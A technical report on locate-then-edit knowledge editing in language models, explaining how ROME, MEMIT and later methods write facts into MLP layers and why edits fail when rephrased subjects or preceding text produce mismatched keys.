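# Whether Edited Facts Are Stored Consistently Inside Language Models: The Match Between Keys and Residuals

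## How editing methods write a fact into a language model

Knowledge editing methods aim to change a language model's answer to a particular factual question while leaving its other behavior alone. A model picks up most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training on text. Some of that knowledge becomes outdated as governments change and companies merge, and some was wrong from the start. Retraining a large model to correct a few facts is very expensive. An editing method instead alters a small part of the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that a prompt that used to produce the old answer produces a new one.

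Researchers in this field write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. This report uses an example throughout from *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), in which an edit changes a model's answer to the prompt "Slovenia belongs to the continent of" from "Europe" to "Antarctica". The new answer is deliberately false. Pretraining would not lead a model to place Slovenia in Antarctica, so if the model gives that answer, the edit must have produced it.

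This report covers locate-then-edit methods, which pick out particular layers of the model and rewrite their weights using a formula. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), both from 2022, established the approach, and later methods such as PMET and AlphaEdit modify it.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from Yan and colleagues, "Slovenia" splits into "Sloven" and "ia". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters used in much of the early work, has 28 layers.

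Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and only forward, from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there:

hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

Here hˡ is the residual stream, the running vector at one token position, after layer l. Attention adds aˡ to it and the MLP adds mˡ. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the last token by an output matrix and converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. For the Slovenia prompt, an unedited model gives "Europe" a high probability.

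Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the residual stream at "ia" contains information about "Slovenia" and any text before it, but not about "belongs to the continent of", which comes after. The methods below all write the new fact at the "ia" position.

### The MLP layer as a memory

An MLP layer consists of two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function σ between them. The first matrix expands the incoming vector, typically to four times its length, and the second brings it back to the original size:

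k = σ(W_in γ(h)),  v = Wk

where γ rescales the input h, which is the residual stream as it enters the MLP.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described this layer as a memory, a description that is now common. They treated each row of the first matrix as a key and the matching row of the second matrix as its value, and called each such pair a memory cell. An input that resembles a key activates it, and the layer outputs the sum of the values, each weighted by its key's activation. They sampled 160 keys from a small model with 16 layers and 247 million parameters, and asked graduate students to look at the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one recognizable pattern for every key. For example, one key responded to text ending in the word "press". But a single cell rarely determined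 the output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 cells in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every cell.

ROME also uses keys and values, but defines them as whole vectors. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) took the key to be the vector k of all the activations that enter the second matrix, W, and the value to be the whole vector v that comes out. This makes W a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. If the columns of a matrix K are keys and the columns of V are the corresponding values, W can store all the pairs at once, approximately, by satisfying WK ≈ V. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also calls the activations "keys", but its values are still the separate feature vectors of the second matrix.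 From here on, "key" and "value" are used in ROME's sense.

Meng and colleagues used a procedure they named causal tracing to find which layers and token positions matter for recalling a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 facts that it answered correctly. Then they added noise to the subject's tokens, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They repeated the noisy run while restoring one internal vector at a time to its value from the clean run. Restoring the residual stream at the last subject token, at layer 15, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring MLP outputs around that site raised it by 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs by only 1.6. On this evidence they chose to edit the MLP layers in the middle of the model, at the last subject token. Some facts did not fit this pattern.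 For example, the decisive token for the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters was in "Mitsubishi", not in "Electric".

### Reading the key and finding the value

To edit the Slovenia fact, ROME first needs the key that the model produces for Slovenia. It runs text containing the name through the model and records k at the token "ia" in the chosen layer. The result depends on the words that come before the name, so Meng and colleagues placed random snippets of model-generated text in front of it and averaged:

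k∗ = (1/N) Σⱼ k(xⱼ + s)

Here s is the subject, xⱼ is the j-th random prefix and N is the number of prefixes. The paper's main text gives 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens; the implementation notes give 20, half of them five tokens long and half ten. Averaging over prefixes raised the overall editing score on GPT-2 XL from 86.1 to 89.2, and adding prefixes of 50 tokens hardly changed it (89.3). The prefixes vary only the text before the subject's name.

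ROME next finds the value v∗, the vector that the MLP layer should output at "ia" so that the model answers "Antarctica". It searches for this vector by gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps, and keeps the model's weights fixed during the search. At each step, it replaces the layer's output at "ia" with a candidate vector z, runs the rest of the model, and adjusts z to reduce a loss with two terms. The first is the average of −log P("Antarctica") over the prompt with its different random prefixes, which falls as the new answer becomes more probable. The second is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the model's predictions after "Slovenia is a" with and without the replacement, which discourages a vector that makes the model stop treating Slovenia as a country. The search takes at most 20 steps.

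The key therefore represents only the subject, so the value has to encode both the relation and the new object. A question about Slovenia's capital produces nearly the same key at "ia" as a question about its continent, and the edited layer adds the same new vector for both. The later layers have to use this vector to answer one question but not the other.

### ROME's formula for one fact

Once k∗ and v∗ are known, the remaining step is to change W so that it maps k∗ to v∗ while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. Meng and colleagues posed this as a constrained least-squares problem, choosing a new matrix Ŵ that minimizes ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk∗ = v∗.

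The solution takes only a few lines. Assume that the original W already fits the old pairs as well as a matrix can, which means that WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Adding the exact condition with a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ gives ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (Ŵ − W)KKᵀ = Λk∗ᵀ. Writing C for KKᵀ and ΔW for Ŵ − W, this becomes

ΔW = Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ

and substituting it into the condition Ŵk∗ = v∗ fixes Λ:

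Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

The difference v∗ − Wk∗ is the vector the layer should output for Slovenia minus the one it outputs now. The matrix C describes which directions keys usually take. Nobody outside the training process has the true K, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys collected while the model processed Wikipedia articles. Multiplying k∗ by C⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions that many keys share and increases the weight of those specific to Slovenia, so ordinary text triggers the change only weakly. The denominator is a number that scales the update so that the layer outputs exactly v∗ when the key is exactly k∗.

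The matrix ΔW has rank one, meaning that whatever key arrives, the output can only move along the single direction Λ. The key decides how far. For some other key k′, multiplying out gives

ΔW k′ = (v∗ − Wk∗) × (k′ᵀC⁻¹k∗) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

so the layer delivers the new fact in proportion to k′ᵀC⁻¹k∗, the whitened similarity of the two keys. A database would either find a record or fail to find it. Here a key that matches at 30% retrieves 30% of the change, and whether that suffices to turn "Europe" into "Antarctica" depends on the rest of the model.

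### MEMIT's formula for many facts

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and repeating it many times damages the model. On GPT-J it worked well for up to 10 edits and deteriorated from 32 onward, according to Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. Their method, MEMIT, computes one update for all the new facts together. It drops the exact condition and minimizes the sum of the squared errors on old and new pairs. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the main difference between the two objectives: ROME imposes the new fact as an equality, MEMIT treats it as a least-squares goal, and the relaxed form is what permits a closed formula for a whole batch. The update Δ satisfies

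Δ(C_p + KKᵀ) = RKᵀ

In this formula, K holds the keys of the facts to be inserted, one column per fact, whereas in ROME it held the old keys. Each column of R = M − WK is the change one fact needs, since M contains the desired outputs and WK the present ones. The matrix C_p represents the knowledge to be preserved. It is the average of kkᵀ over keys from ordinary text, multiplied by a constant λ that sets the weight of the old pairs relative to the new. For GPT-J the authors used λ = 15,000. Raising λ improved specificity and fluency but lowered success on the edits.

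Under the softer goal, even a fact edited alone gets a little less than the change r it needs. The formula gives Δk = r × a/(1 + a), where a = kᵀC_p⁻¹k, and the shortfall grows with λ. In a larger batch, the facts also affect one another because they share one matrix. The gap between Δk and r for a given fact is its reconstruction error.

MEMIT also edits several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds, again by gradient descent, a vector that makes the model give the new answer when added to the residual stream after the last of these layers. It then updates layer 3 with a change meant to supply one sixth of this vector, runs the model again, and measures what is still missing. The update to layer 4 is meant to supply one fifth of that remainder, and the process continues until layer 8, where the update is meant to supply all that is left.

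PMET refines the search for the target vectors by optimizing the attention and MLP outputs together. AlphaEdit projects the update onto directions in which the preserved keys have no component, so the old outputs should not change. Both methods still use keys and target values and solve a linear problem to find the update.

### Two meanings of "residual"

The literature uses "residual" for two different things, sometimes on the same page. One is the residual stream, the running vector at a token position that every layer adds to. It exists in every transformer, edited or not, and is named after the residual connections that carry a layer's input past the layer.

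Each edit has its own residual embedding, a column of R equal to the desired vector minus the vector the unedited weights produce. For a single fact edited with ROME, it is v∗ − Wk∗. The name comes from statistics, where a residual is the part of a target that a fitted model misses. The residual embedding is easy to confuse with the residual stream because the two are related. The MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so a fully successful edit changes the stream at "ia" by exactly the residual embedding.

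### Benchmarks and scores

Most results on editing come from two datasets. Meng, Bau and colleagues built CounterFact for the ROME paper. It has 21,919 records, each with a false answer to which the model initially assigns a low probability. One record changes the position of the American football player Percy Snow from linebacker to goaltender. Each record also has two paraphrases of the prompt and ten prompts about neighboring subjects, which are other subjects that share the old answer. ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) is an older question-answering dataset, and its edits insert correct facts. Each record includes a rephrased question and an unrelated one.

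Four scores summarize how well an edit worked. Applied to Slovenia, they would look like this:

| Score | Example prompt | Answer that counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Slovenia belongs to the continent of | Antarctica |
| Generalization | The continent that contains Slovenia is | Antarctica |
| Specificity | Croatia belongs to the continent of | Europe |
| Portability | Ljubljana lies on the continent of | Antarctica |

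The paraphrases in CounterFact reword the relation and often put an unrelated sentence in front, but they keep the subject's name unchanged. A high generalization score therefore does not show whether the edit works for "the Republic of Slovenia". Portability requires the model to reason from the new fact, here by combining it with the knowledge that Ljubljana is in Slovenia. CounterFact and ZsRE in their usual form do not measure portability, so researchers use other datasets, such as CounterFactPlus and Wiki-recent, which contains 1,266 facts added to the Wikidata database after July 2022. Some of Wiki-recent's portability prompts replace the subject with an alias.

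The same score can be based on either of two criteria. In the original CounterFact tests, an edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more likely than the old one, P(Antarctica) > P(Europe). The stricter criterion requires the new answer to be the most probable continuation, so that the model would actually output it. If the model assigns 4% to "Antarctica", 3% to "Europe" and 20% to "the" after an edit, the edit meets only the first criterion.

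Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *EAMET*, argue that the looser criterion has made methods look better than they are. With 10,000 CounterFact edits on GPT-J, MEMIT reached 98.9% efficacy by the looser criterion in its original 2022 evaluation. Dai and colleagues used MEMIT to insert the same number of CounterFact facts and applied the stricter criterion. Efficacy was 24.95% on LLaMA2-7B, 62.11% on Deepseek-7B, 90.06% on Qwen2.5-7B and 93.76% on LLaMA3-8B. These results are not directly comparable with the 2022 figure, because the models differ and Dai and colleagues also put short unrelated prefixes before each prompt, which makes the test harder. But efficacy also varied widely among their own four models, which were all tested with the same criterion and prefixes, so the model matters at least as much as the choice of criterion. MEMIT's original evaluation on ZsRE had already used the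 stricter criterion and found 96.7% efficacy on GPT-J. Efficacy figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model, the number of edits and the criterion.

An edited model can score perfectly on efficacy and still use the new fact poorly. In *STEAM*, Jeong, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied ROME to GPT-J on CounterFactPlus and measured 100% efficacy, 99.5% on paraphrases and 32.4% portability. The edited model almost always repeated the new fact but failed on about two thirds of the questions that required reasoning from it. This gap is the reason to examine how the model stores the fact internally.

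### What "stored consistently" can mean

The layer outputs the new value only to the extent that the incoming key matches k∗, so the fact is stored consistently only if every way of referring to Slovenia produces nearly the same key. Yan and colleagues report that the Antarctica edit often fails when the prompt uses "Republic of Slovenia", when a long passage precedes it, or when the tokens of the name are shuffled. A shuffled name is not a real wording of the fact, but it shows how much the key depends on token order.

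**Similar keys need similar residual embeddings** when a method inserts several facts together. The method uses one matrix Δ for all of them. Because Δ is linear, two almost equal keys receive almost equal changes unless Δ has very large entries, which the term C_p penalizes. If one edit places Slovenia in Antarctica and another places a country with nearly the same key in Africa, at least one of the two countries will probably get the wrong change. Dai and colleagues call such a conflict embedding misalignment and measure it with a misalignment score.

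An edit can deliver its value in full and still leave the residual stream in a different state from the one a genuine fact produces. Jeong and colleagues compared the residual stream for edited facts with that for facts the model already knew and that had the same answer, and found that the two separate from the middle layers onward. For Slovenia, the comparison would be with a prompt such as "The South Pole lies on the continent of". The search for v∗ gives no reason to expect a match, because apart from the check on "Slovenia is a", it rewards only a high probability of "Antarctica" at the output, however the later layers produce it.

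## Whether different wordings of a fact produce the same key

ROME writes a new fact at one key, k∗. If the fact is about Slovenia, a later prompt may use another name for the country or mention it after a page of other text, and the model then computes a different key at the last subject token. Whether the edit still works depends on how much of the change this key retrieves.

### The fraction of an edit that another key retrieves

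By ROME's formula, a prompt with the key k′ gets the old output Wk′ plus a share f(k′) of the intended change v∗ − Wk∗, where

f(k′) = (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k′) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

The number f(k′) is the retrieval fraction. It equals 1 when k′ is exactly k∗ and 0 when the whitened similarity of the two keys is zero. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the same fraction and gave it a geometric meaning. Multiplying every key by C^(−1/2) "whitens" them, which means that the transformed keys vary equally in all directions. If u∗ and u′ are the whitened versions of k∗ and k′, and θ is the angle between them, then

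f(k′) = (‖u′‖ / ‖u∗‖) × cos θ

So the fraction depends on length as well as direction. A key that points the same way as k∗ but is longer receives more than the intended change, and a key at more than 90 degrees to k∗ receives a change in the opposite direction.

MEMIT gives the same result for a single fact in a single layer. Its update adds r × (kᵀC_p⁻¹k′)/(1 + a) to the layer's output for the key k′ and r × a/(1 + a) to its output for the edited key k, where a = kᵀC_p⁻¹k. The ratio of the first to the second is (kᵀC_p⁻¹k′)/(kᵀC_p⁻¹k). The weight λ cancels, so stronger protection of old knowledge weakens the edit by the same proportion for every wording.

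A model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities. As an invented example, suppose that for Slovenia the logit of "Europe" is 5 higher than that of "Antarctica" before the edit, and that the full change shifts the difference by 10 in favor of "Antarctica". If the effect is proportional to the fraction f, the answer flips when f exceeds 0.5.

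| Retrieval fraction | Shift toward "Antarctica" | Lead of "Antarctica" over "Europe" | Probability of "Antarctica" if only these two compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 5 | 99% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.3 | 3 | −2 | 12% |

At 0.6 the model still outputs the new answer, with less confidence. At 0.3 it outputs "Europe", although the weights contain the edit and the layer has delivered part of it. In a real model the threshold differs from prompt to prompt, because the old answer's initial lead varies and the later layers do not respond in exact proportion.

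The old output Wk′ also remains in the sum. Yan and colleagues call an edit a patch because it adds a vector that outweighs the old answer but leaves the stored association in place. If the key retrieves too little of the patch, the model gives the old answer.

### How similar the keys have to be

Yan and colleagues turned this into two conditions on the whitened similarity β = k′ᵀC⁻¹k∗. For every wording of the edited fact, β must be large enough:

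β ≥ (ε₁ + ε₂) / (‖(w_new − w_old)ᵀW_V‖ × ‖v∗‖)

For every unrelated key, it should be small enough:

|β| ≤ ε₃ / (max ‖w − w_new‖ × ‖W_V‖ × ‖v∗‖)

Here w_new and w_old are the output vectors for "Antarctica" and "Europe", and the maximum is over the output vectors w of all tokens. W_V is the matrix through which attention carries the edited layer's output to the end of the prompt. ε₁ is the old answer's lead before the edit, ε₂ is the lead the new answer should have after it, and ε₃ is the lead over "Antarctica" of the correct answer to an unrelated prompt.

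The derivation makes the large simplification that a single attention layer connects the edited layer to the output. It also treats the retrieved vector as βv∗ and leaves out ROME's division by k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗. The bounds therefore can't be used as numerical thresholds for a real edit. An edit that falls below the lower bound must fail under these assumptions, but an unrelated key above the upper bound may still be unharmed, because the upper bound covers the worst case.

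They mainly show why a stronger edit does not solve the problem. The length of v∗ appears in both denominators, so doubling it halves the similarity that "Republic of Slovenia" needs and the similarity at which an unrelated country becomes vulnerable. Only keys that separate the two groups better can satisfy both conditions. ROME still seems to rely on strength, since Yan and colleagues found that values in LLaMA-2-7B were much longer after an edit than before it.

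### How similar the keys are

Yan and colleagues measured the keys of 100 CounterFact subjects at layer 5 of LLaMA-2-7B. They asked GPT-4o mini for ten other ways to refer to each subject. They also shuffled the tokens of each name into ten random orders, and put 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text before the prompt. They divided each whitened similarity by the subject's similarity to itself to get a retrieval fraction.

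Rephrasing or shuffling the subject generally lowered the fraction from 1.0 to less than 0.4, and sometimes to the level of randomly chosen keys. Long preceding text generally lowered it less, but the values ranged widely, from 0.2 to 0.9. In a two-dimensional plot of the keys for Slovenia, long context shifts the key only slightly. Some rephrasings lie close to the original, while others lie far from it, as do all the shuffled names.

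ROME's edits to LLaMA-2-7B succeeded on 61.0% of rephrased subjects, 89.8% of prompts with long preceding text, and 13.0% of prompts with shuffled names. Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B gave similar results, with 71.1% and 63.2% on rephrased subjects. With the threshold of 0.5 from the example above, most edits would have failed on rephrased subjects, so many edits must work at fractions below 0.4. This is probably because the search for v∗ keeps raising the probability of "Antarctica" well after the answer flips, which makes much of the change surplus. The three tests still rank in the same order by success rate as by key similarity, with long context highest on both.

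### Different subjects with nearly the same key

The upper bound fails when an unrelated subject has a key close to k∗. Such pairs are uncommon. Hu and colleagues computed the retrieval fraction between 128 CounterFact subjects in eleven models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama-2-13B. Most values were near zero, with a long tail, and they clustered more tightly in larger models of the same family.

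In the tail, the fraction between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was 1.00 at the first layer of GPT-J, as was the fraction between "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". An edit at that layer that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. The names in each pair end in the same characters. GPT-J computes attention and the MLP in parallel from the same input, so the key at its first layer contains nothing from the earlier tokens of the name, which probably explains the perfect match. Editing methods normally work a few layers higher.

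Yan and colleagues looked for collisions at the layer that ROME edits by searching about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for the positions whose keys were closest to those of CounterFact subjects. They excluded mentions of the subjects themselves. The closest match to "Michael Jordan" was a passage about career assists ending in "Kobe", for the basketball player Kobe Bryant. "BMW Z3" matched a passage ending in "The Toyota Celica". The scores for these pairs, 3,898.8 and 3,570.2, are raw similarities, so they do not measure what fraction of an edit would spill over. The search also selected only the ten closest matches for each subject from a very large text. It shows that many subjects have close neighbors, which tend to be things of the same kind.

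*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) reports a similar pattern with ordinary cosine similarity, which does not correct for how keys are distributed. The average similarity was close to zero across 200 pairs of subjects, but around 0.5 for pairs that share both tokens and meaning. In one test, an edit stating that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16 also changed the model's answer for the iPhone 11.

### A separate pathway for keys

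If the model's own activations make poor keys, an editing method can transform them before they reach the edited matrix. Yan and colleagues did this with the Robust Edit Pathway (REP), a small trained network placed between the key and W:

k̂ = k + g(k) × p(k)

The function p computes a correction to the key, and the gate g controls whether that correction is applied at each token. Training moves the keys of several wordings of the subject closer to k∗, as measured by whitened similarity, and a second term in the loss keeps k∗ itself from moving. In early versions, training raised the similarity by making the keys longer, so the loss now scales each key to unit length. Training takes ten steps for each edit and never uses the new answer.

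The table gives success rates for ROME on LLaMA-2-7B across 400 CounterFact facts edited one at a time. Half of the test wordings had appeared in REP's training and half were new.

| Change to the prompt | Wordings used in training: ROME alone → with REP | New wordings: ROME alone → with REP |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased subject | 61.0% → 88.0% | 62.6% → 75.5% |
| Shuffled subject | 13.0% → 59.9% | 13.7% → 28.7% |
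| Long preceding text | 89.8% → 91.7% | 89.8% → 91.3% |

The new wordings are the fairer test, since no training set covers every way to mention a country. On these, REP removed about a third of the failures on rephrased subjects. The paper's headline gain of 66.4 points was measured on shuffled names that REP had seen in training, using REP with EMMET, a method that applies ROME's exact condition to a batch of facts.

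These results are the best evidence that mismatched keys cause failures, because REP changes the keys without changing v∗ or the editing formula. REP also lowered specificity, by an amount that depended on the model. Specificity fell from 96.1% to 94.6% with ROME on LLaMA-2-7B, but from 92.5% to 76.4% with EMMET on Qwen2-7B, so there the network was also moving other subjects' keys toward the edited fact's key.

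### ROME's code used two keys for one fact

Even the prompt used for the edit does not produce exactly k∗, because k∗ is an average over prompts with random prefixes. Call the key from the plain prompt k₀. In 2024, two groups independently found that ROME's published code mixed the two keys. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, wrote out the equation that the code computes:

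ΔW_code = (v∗ − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k₀)

The derivation has k∗ in all of these places. The error doesn't show up on the plain prompt, because multiplying ΔW_code by k₀ cancels the denominator and gives exactly v∗ − Wk₀, so the edit succeeds when tested on that prompt. For a prompt that does produce k∗, this change is multiplied by (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)/(k∗ᵀC⁻¹k₀). This factor is close to 1 if the two keys are similar, but becomes very large if they are nearly unrelated, because the denominator is then close to zero.

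*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) measured the denominator. Earlier work had identified CounterFact facts for which a single edit ruins the model. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 on these facts and 9.60 on 1,000 ordinary ones. The averages were 0.04 and 12.78 in GPT-J, and 0.01 and 2.63 in Llama-2-7B. The numerators differed far less between the two groups, by a factor of about two in GPT-2 XL.

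Suppose k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗ is 10. With a denominator of 10, another subject whose whitened similarity to k∗ is 1 receives 10% of the change, which is usually harmless. With a denominator of 0.04, that subject receives 25 times the change, and any text that produces k∗ itself receives 250 times the change. The edited layer then adds huge vectors to the residual stream on ordinary text. Yang and colleagues tracked this through perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well. GPT-2 XL's perplexity was 68.77 before editing and 26,084.66 after the worst single edit.

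In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the facts that caused a collapse had a one-token subject at the start of the prompt. The first token of a text has no earlier tokens to attend to, and its key differs sharply from keys at later positions. For such a subject, k₀ is a first-token key. Every prompt used to compute k∗ had a prefix, so k∗ is an average of later-token keys, and k₀ and k∗ have almost no whitened similarity.

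Yang and colleagues checked this explanation in several ways. The first tokens of ordinary prompts had the same unusual keys, and putting random text in front of the problem prompts made their keys normal. In the encoder of T5-3B, where every token can attend to both earlier and later tokens, the first token did not stand out. Position embeddings, the vectors that encode a token's position, explained only part of the effect. Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B avoid the problem because they insert a special marker at the start of every text, so the subject is never first. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, these models collapsed too. Llama-2-7B also has its own 21 problem facts among CounterFact's 21,919. Their subjects end in a period, and the cause is unknown.

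The fix is to use the same key throughout. Gupta and colleagues proposed r-ROME, which uses the averaged key k∗, and p-ROME, which uses the plain key k₀. C-ROME, from Yang and colleagues, makes the same change as r-ROME. With C-ROME, the highest perplexity on the problem facts was 70.71 for GPT-2 XL, close to the unedited model's.

Gupta and colleagues compared the versions on 5,000 CounterFact facts in GPT-J, counting an edit as a success if the new answer became more probable than the old one. When they made each edit on a fresh copy of the model, efficacy was above 99.7% for all three versions, and generalization was 96.3% for the original code, 99.1% for r-ROME and 97.0% for p-ROME. When they made all 5,000 edits in sequence on one model, final efficacy was 62.4% for the original code, 97.9% for r-ROME and 99.9% for p-ROME. On the smaller GPT-2 XL, generalization was 95.8% for r-ROME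 and 88.7% for p-ROME, which suggests that averaging over prefixes makes a key more useful for other wordings.

Using k∗ everywhere stops the collapse but leaves k₀ and k∗ as different as before. On the problem facts, plain prompts now usually fail to retrieve the edit. C-ROME's efficacy, normally above 90%, was 5.2% in GPT-2 XL, 30.6% in GPT-J and 18.7% in Llama-2-7B. When Yang and colleagues put one of the prefixes from the editing stage before each test prompt, efficacy rose to 100% in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and to 91.3% in Llama-2-7B. The weights were the same in both tests, so the models had stored most of the new facts but usually retrieved them only when irrelevant words came before the subject.

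Generalization on these facts stayed low even with the prefix, at 16.9% in GPT-2 XL, 32.9% in GPT-J and 29.4% in Llama-2-7B, compared with 42% to 50% on the remaining CounterFact facts. A matching key was therefore not enough to make the edits generalize to paraphrases.

### Text that comes before the subject

Text before the subject can change the outcome of any edit, and a first-token subject is an extreme case. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* with a benchmark called CHED, which supplies sentences of up to 20 words to put before the prompt for each of 21,782 CounterFact facts. The sentences contain the subject, the old answer, the new answer, or a word that the Wikidata database links to one of these. For an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport to soccer, one sentence mentions basketball and another mentions FIBA,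 the international basketball federation.

The experiment used MEMIT to make 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. An edit counted as a success only if the model's next 50 tokens contained the new answer and not the old one.

| Text before the prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 90.9% |
| Sentence with the new answer | 93.6% |
| Sentence with the subject | 86.4% |
| Sentence with a word linked to the old answer | 72.7% |
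| Sentence with the old answer | 46.4% |

Dai and colleagues also found that prefixes lowered accuracy in their tests of EAMET. In CHED, however, much of the loss probably has nothing to do with the key. If any change in the preceding text were enough to spoil the key, random text should do about as much harm as a sentence containing a word linked to the old answer. In a second comparison, CHED placed the sentence in the user's turn of a chat and judged only the first ten tokens of the reply. The sentence's content mattered more than its presence. MEMIT succeeded on 73.9% of prompts when the sentence contained the linked word, on 85.2% when a random word replaced it, and on 87.4% with random text.

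Attention can bypass the edited layer's key, because at the end of the prompt the model can attend directly to "basketball" in the earlier sentence. Park, Choi and colleagues found that the linked word was the most attended word in the sentence far more often than chance. The strict scoring adds to the effect because it counts a reply that repeats the old answer from the sentence as a failure, even if the reply also gives the new one.

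Their remedy, CoRE, builds its prefixes from the subject and the old and new answers, whereas MEMIT's prefixes begin with common words such as "The" and "Because". While searching for v∗, CoRE also penalizes differences between the residual streams that different prefixes produce. Success rose from 72.7% to 83.1% when the preceding sentence contained a linked word. In the hardest condition, where that sentence contained the old answer, success rose from 46.4% to 55.4%, so most of the failures remained.

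Dependence on earlier text also appears in methods that compute no key. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, inserted facts by training Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to predict whole passages. The models answered questions about facts near the end of a passage much worse than questions about its beginning, with one measure of word overlap falling by up to 56%. The researchers then put the original preceding text back in front of each question, after checking that it did not contain the answer, and the probability of the correct answer almost recovered.

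They explain this with a theorem about a simplified transformer trained for one step on one example. Two earlier tokens receive nearly all the attention, one relevant to the answer and one incidental. The model predicts from a weighted sum of the two, so training associates the new answer with that sum. The model gives the new answer when both tokens are present, but removing the incidental one changes the sum, and the model returns to what it previously associated with the relevant token. The weighted sum acts as the key, so the new fact is tied to the wording used in training.

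Two simple remedies failed in the experiments. Splitting passages into sentences helped later facts slightly but harmed early ones, perhaps because it left pronouns with nothing to refer to. Training on paraphrases lowered accuracy at every position. The paper's method, COIN, trains the model to make the same prediction from the last few tokens as from the whole preceding text, and it reduced context reliance by 45.2%.

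### Keys that follow words more than meaning

Some editing methods leave the model's weights unchanged and store each edit in a separate table. When a prompt's internal representation is close enough to a stored key, the method supplies the new answer. In *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2025) examined which prompts come close to a key. For example, an edit to "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" should apply to the paraphrase "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" but not to "The twin city of Portsmouth is". In the models they studied, including GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, the Portsmouth prompt was often closer to the edit than the paraphrase was, a problem they call lexical bias. When this happens, no distance threshold can accept the paraphrase and reject the Portsmouth prompt. According to the paper's first version (2024), early layers, except the very first,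 were less affected than later ones.

This result does not carry over directly to ROME. The table's keys represent the whole prompt, so shared words such as "twin city" make two prompts' keys more similar. ROME takes its key from the end of the subject's name, so rewording what follows cannot change the key. ROME has a corresponding weakness to the wording of the name itself, as with "Republic of Slovenia" or the two iPhones, and to any words before it.

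Rizwan and colleagues trained a small network to move paraphrases toward the edit and prompts with overlapping words away from it. Two methods from 2026 extend this idea. *ALOE* (2026) computes its key from the full request and trains on prompts about the same subject with a different relation, which should not trigger the edit. ROME cannot make this distinction, since two questions about Slovenia can produce identical keys. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) takes its keys from a separate sentence encoder, a model trained to give paraphrases similar vectors. Most locate-then-edit research still takes the key from the subject's last token, as ROME does. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026) uses this position and describes it as the most effective.

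### Removing what many subjects share

A locate-then-edit method can also use only part of the model's own key. In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) assume that a key mixes features specific to one entity with features common to many, such as being a proper noun. An edit that acts on the common features will affect other subjects.

To find these features, they collected the keys of 10,000 entities in a matrix and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the matrix's total squared size. They took the strongest directions, enough to cover 40% of this total in Llama-3-8B and 60% in GPT-J and Qwen2.5-7B. If the columns of U are these directions, the new key is

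k_SUIT = k − UUᵀk

ROME's factor C⁻¹ reduces the weight of common directions, whereas SUIT removes them from the key used for the edit. SUIT also limits the change in the residual stream to two directions, one that mainly promotes the new answer and one that mainly suppresses the old one.

One test measured how much of an edit acts through the shared part of a key. The measure was the squared length of the change produced by this part alone, divided by the squared length of the change produced by the full key. On prompts about neighboring subjects, where the edit should have no effect, the ratio was 0.68 for MEMIT, 0.81 for AlphaEdit and 0.02 for SUIT. Most of the unwanted change in the two older methods therefore came through features that many subjects share.

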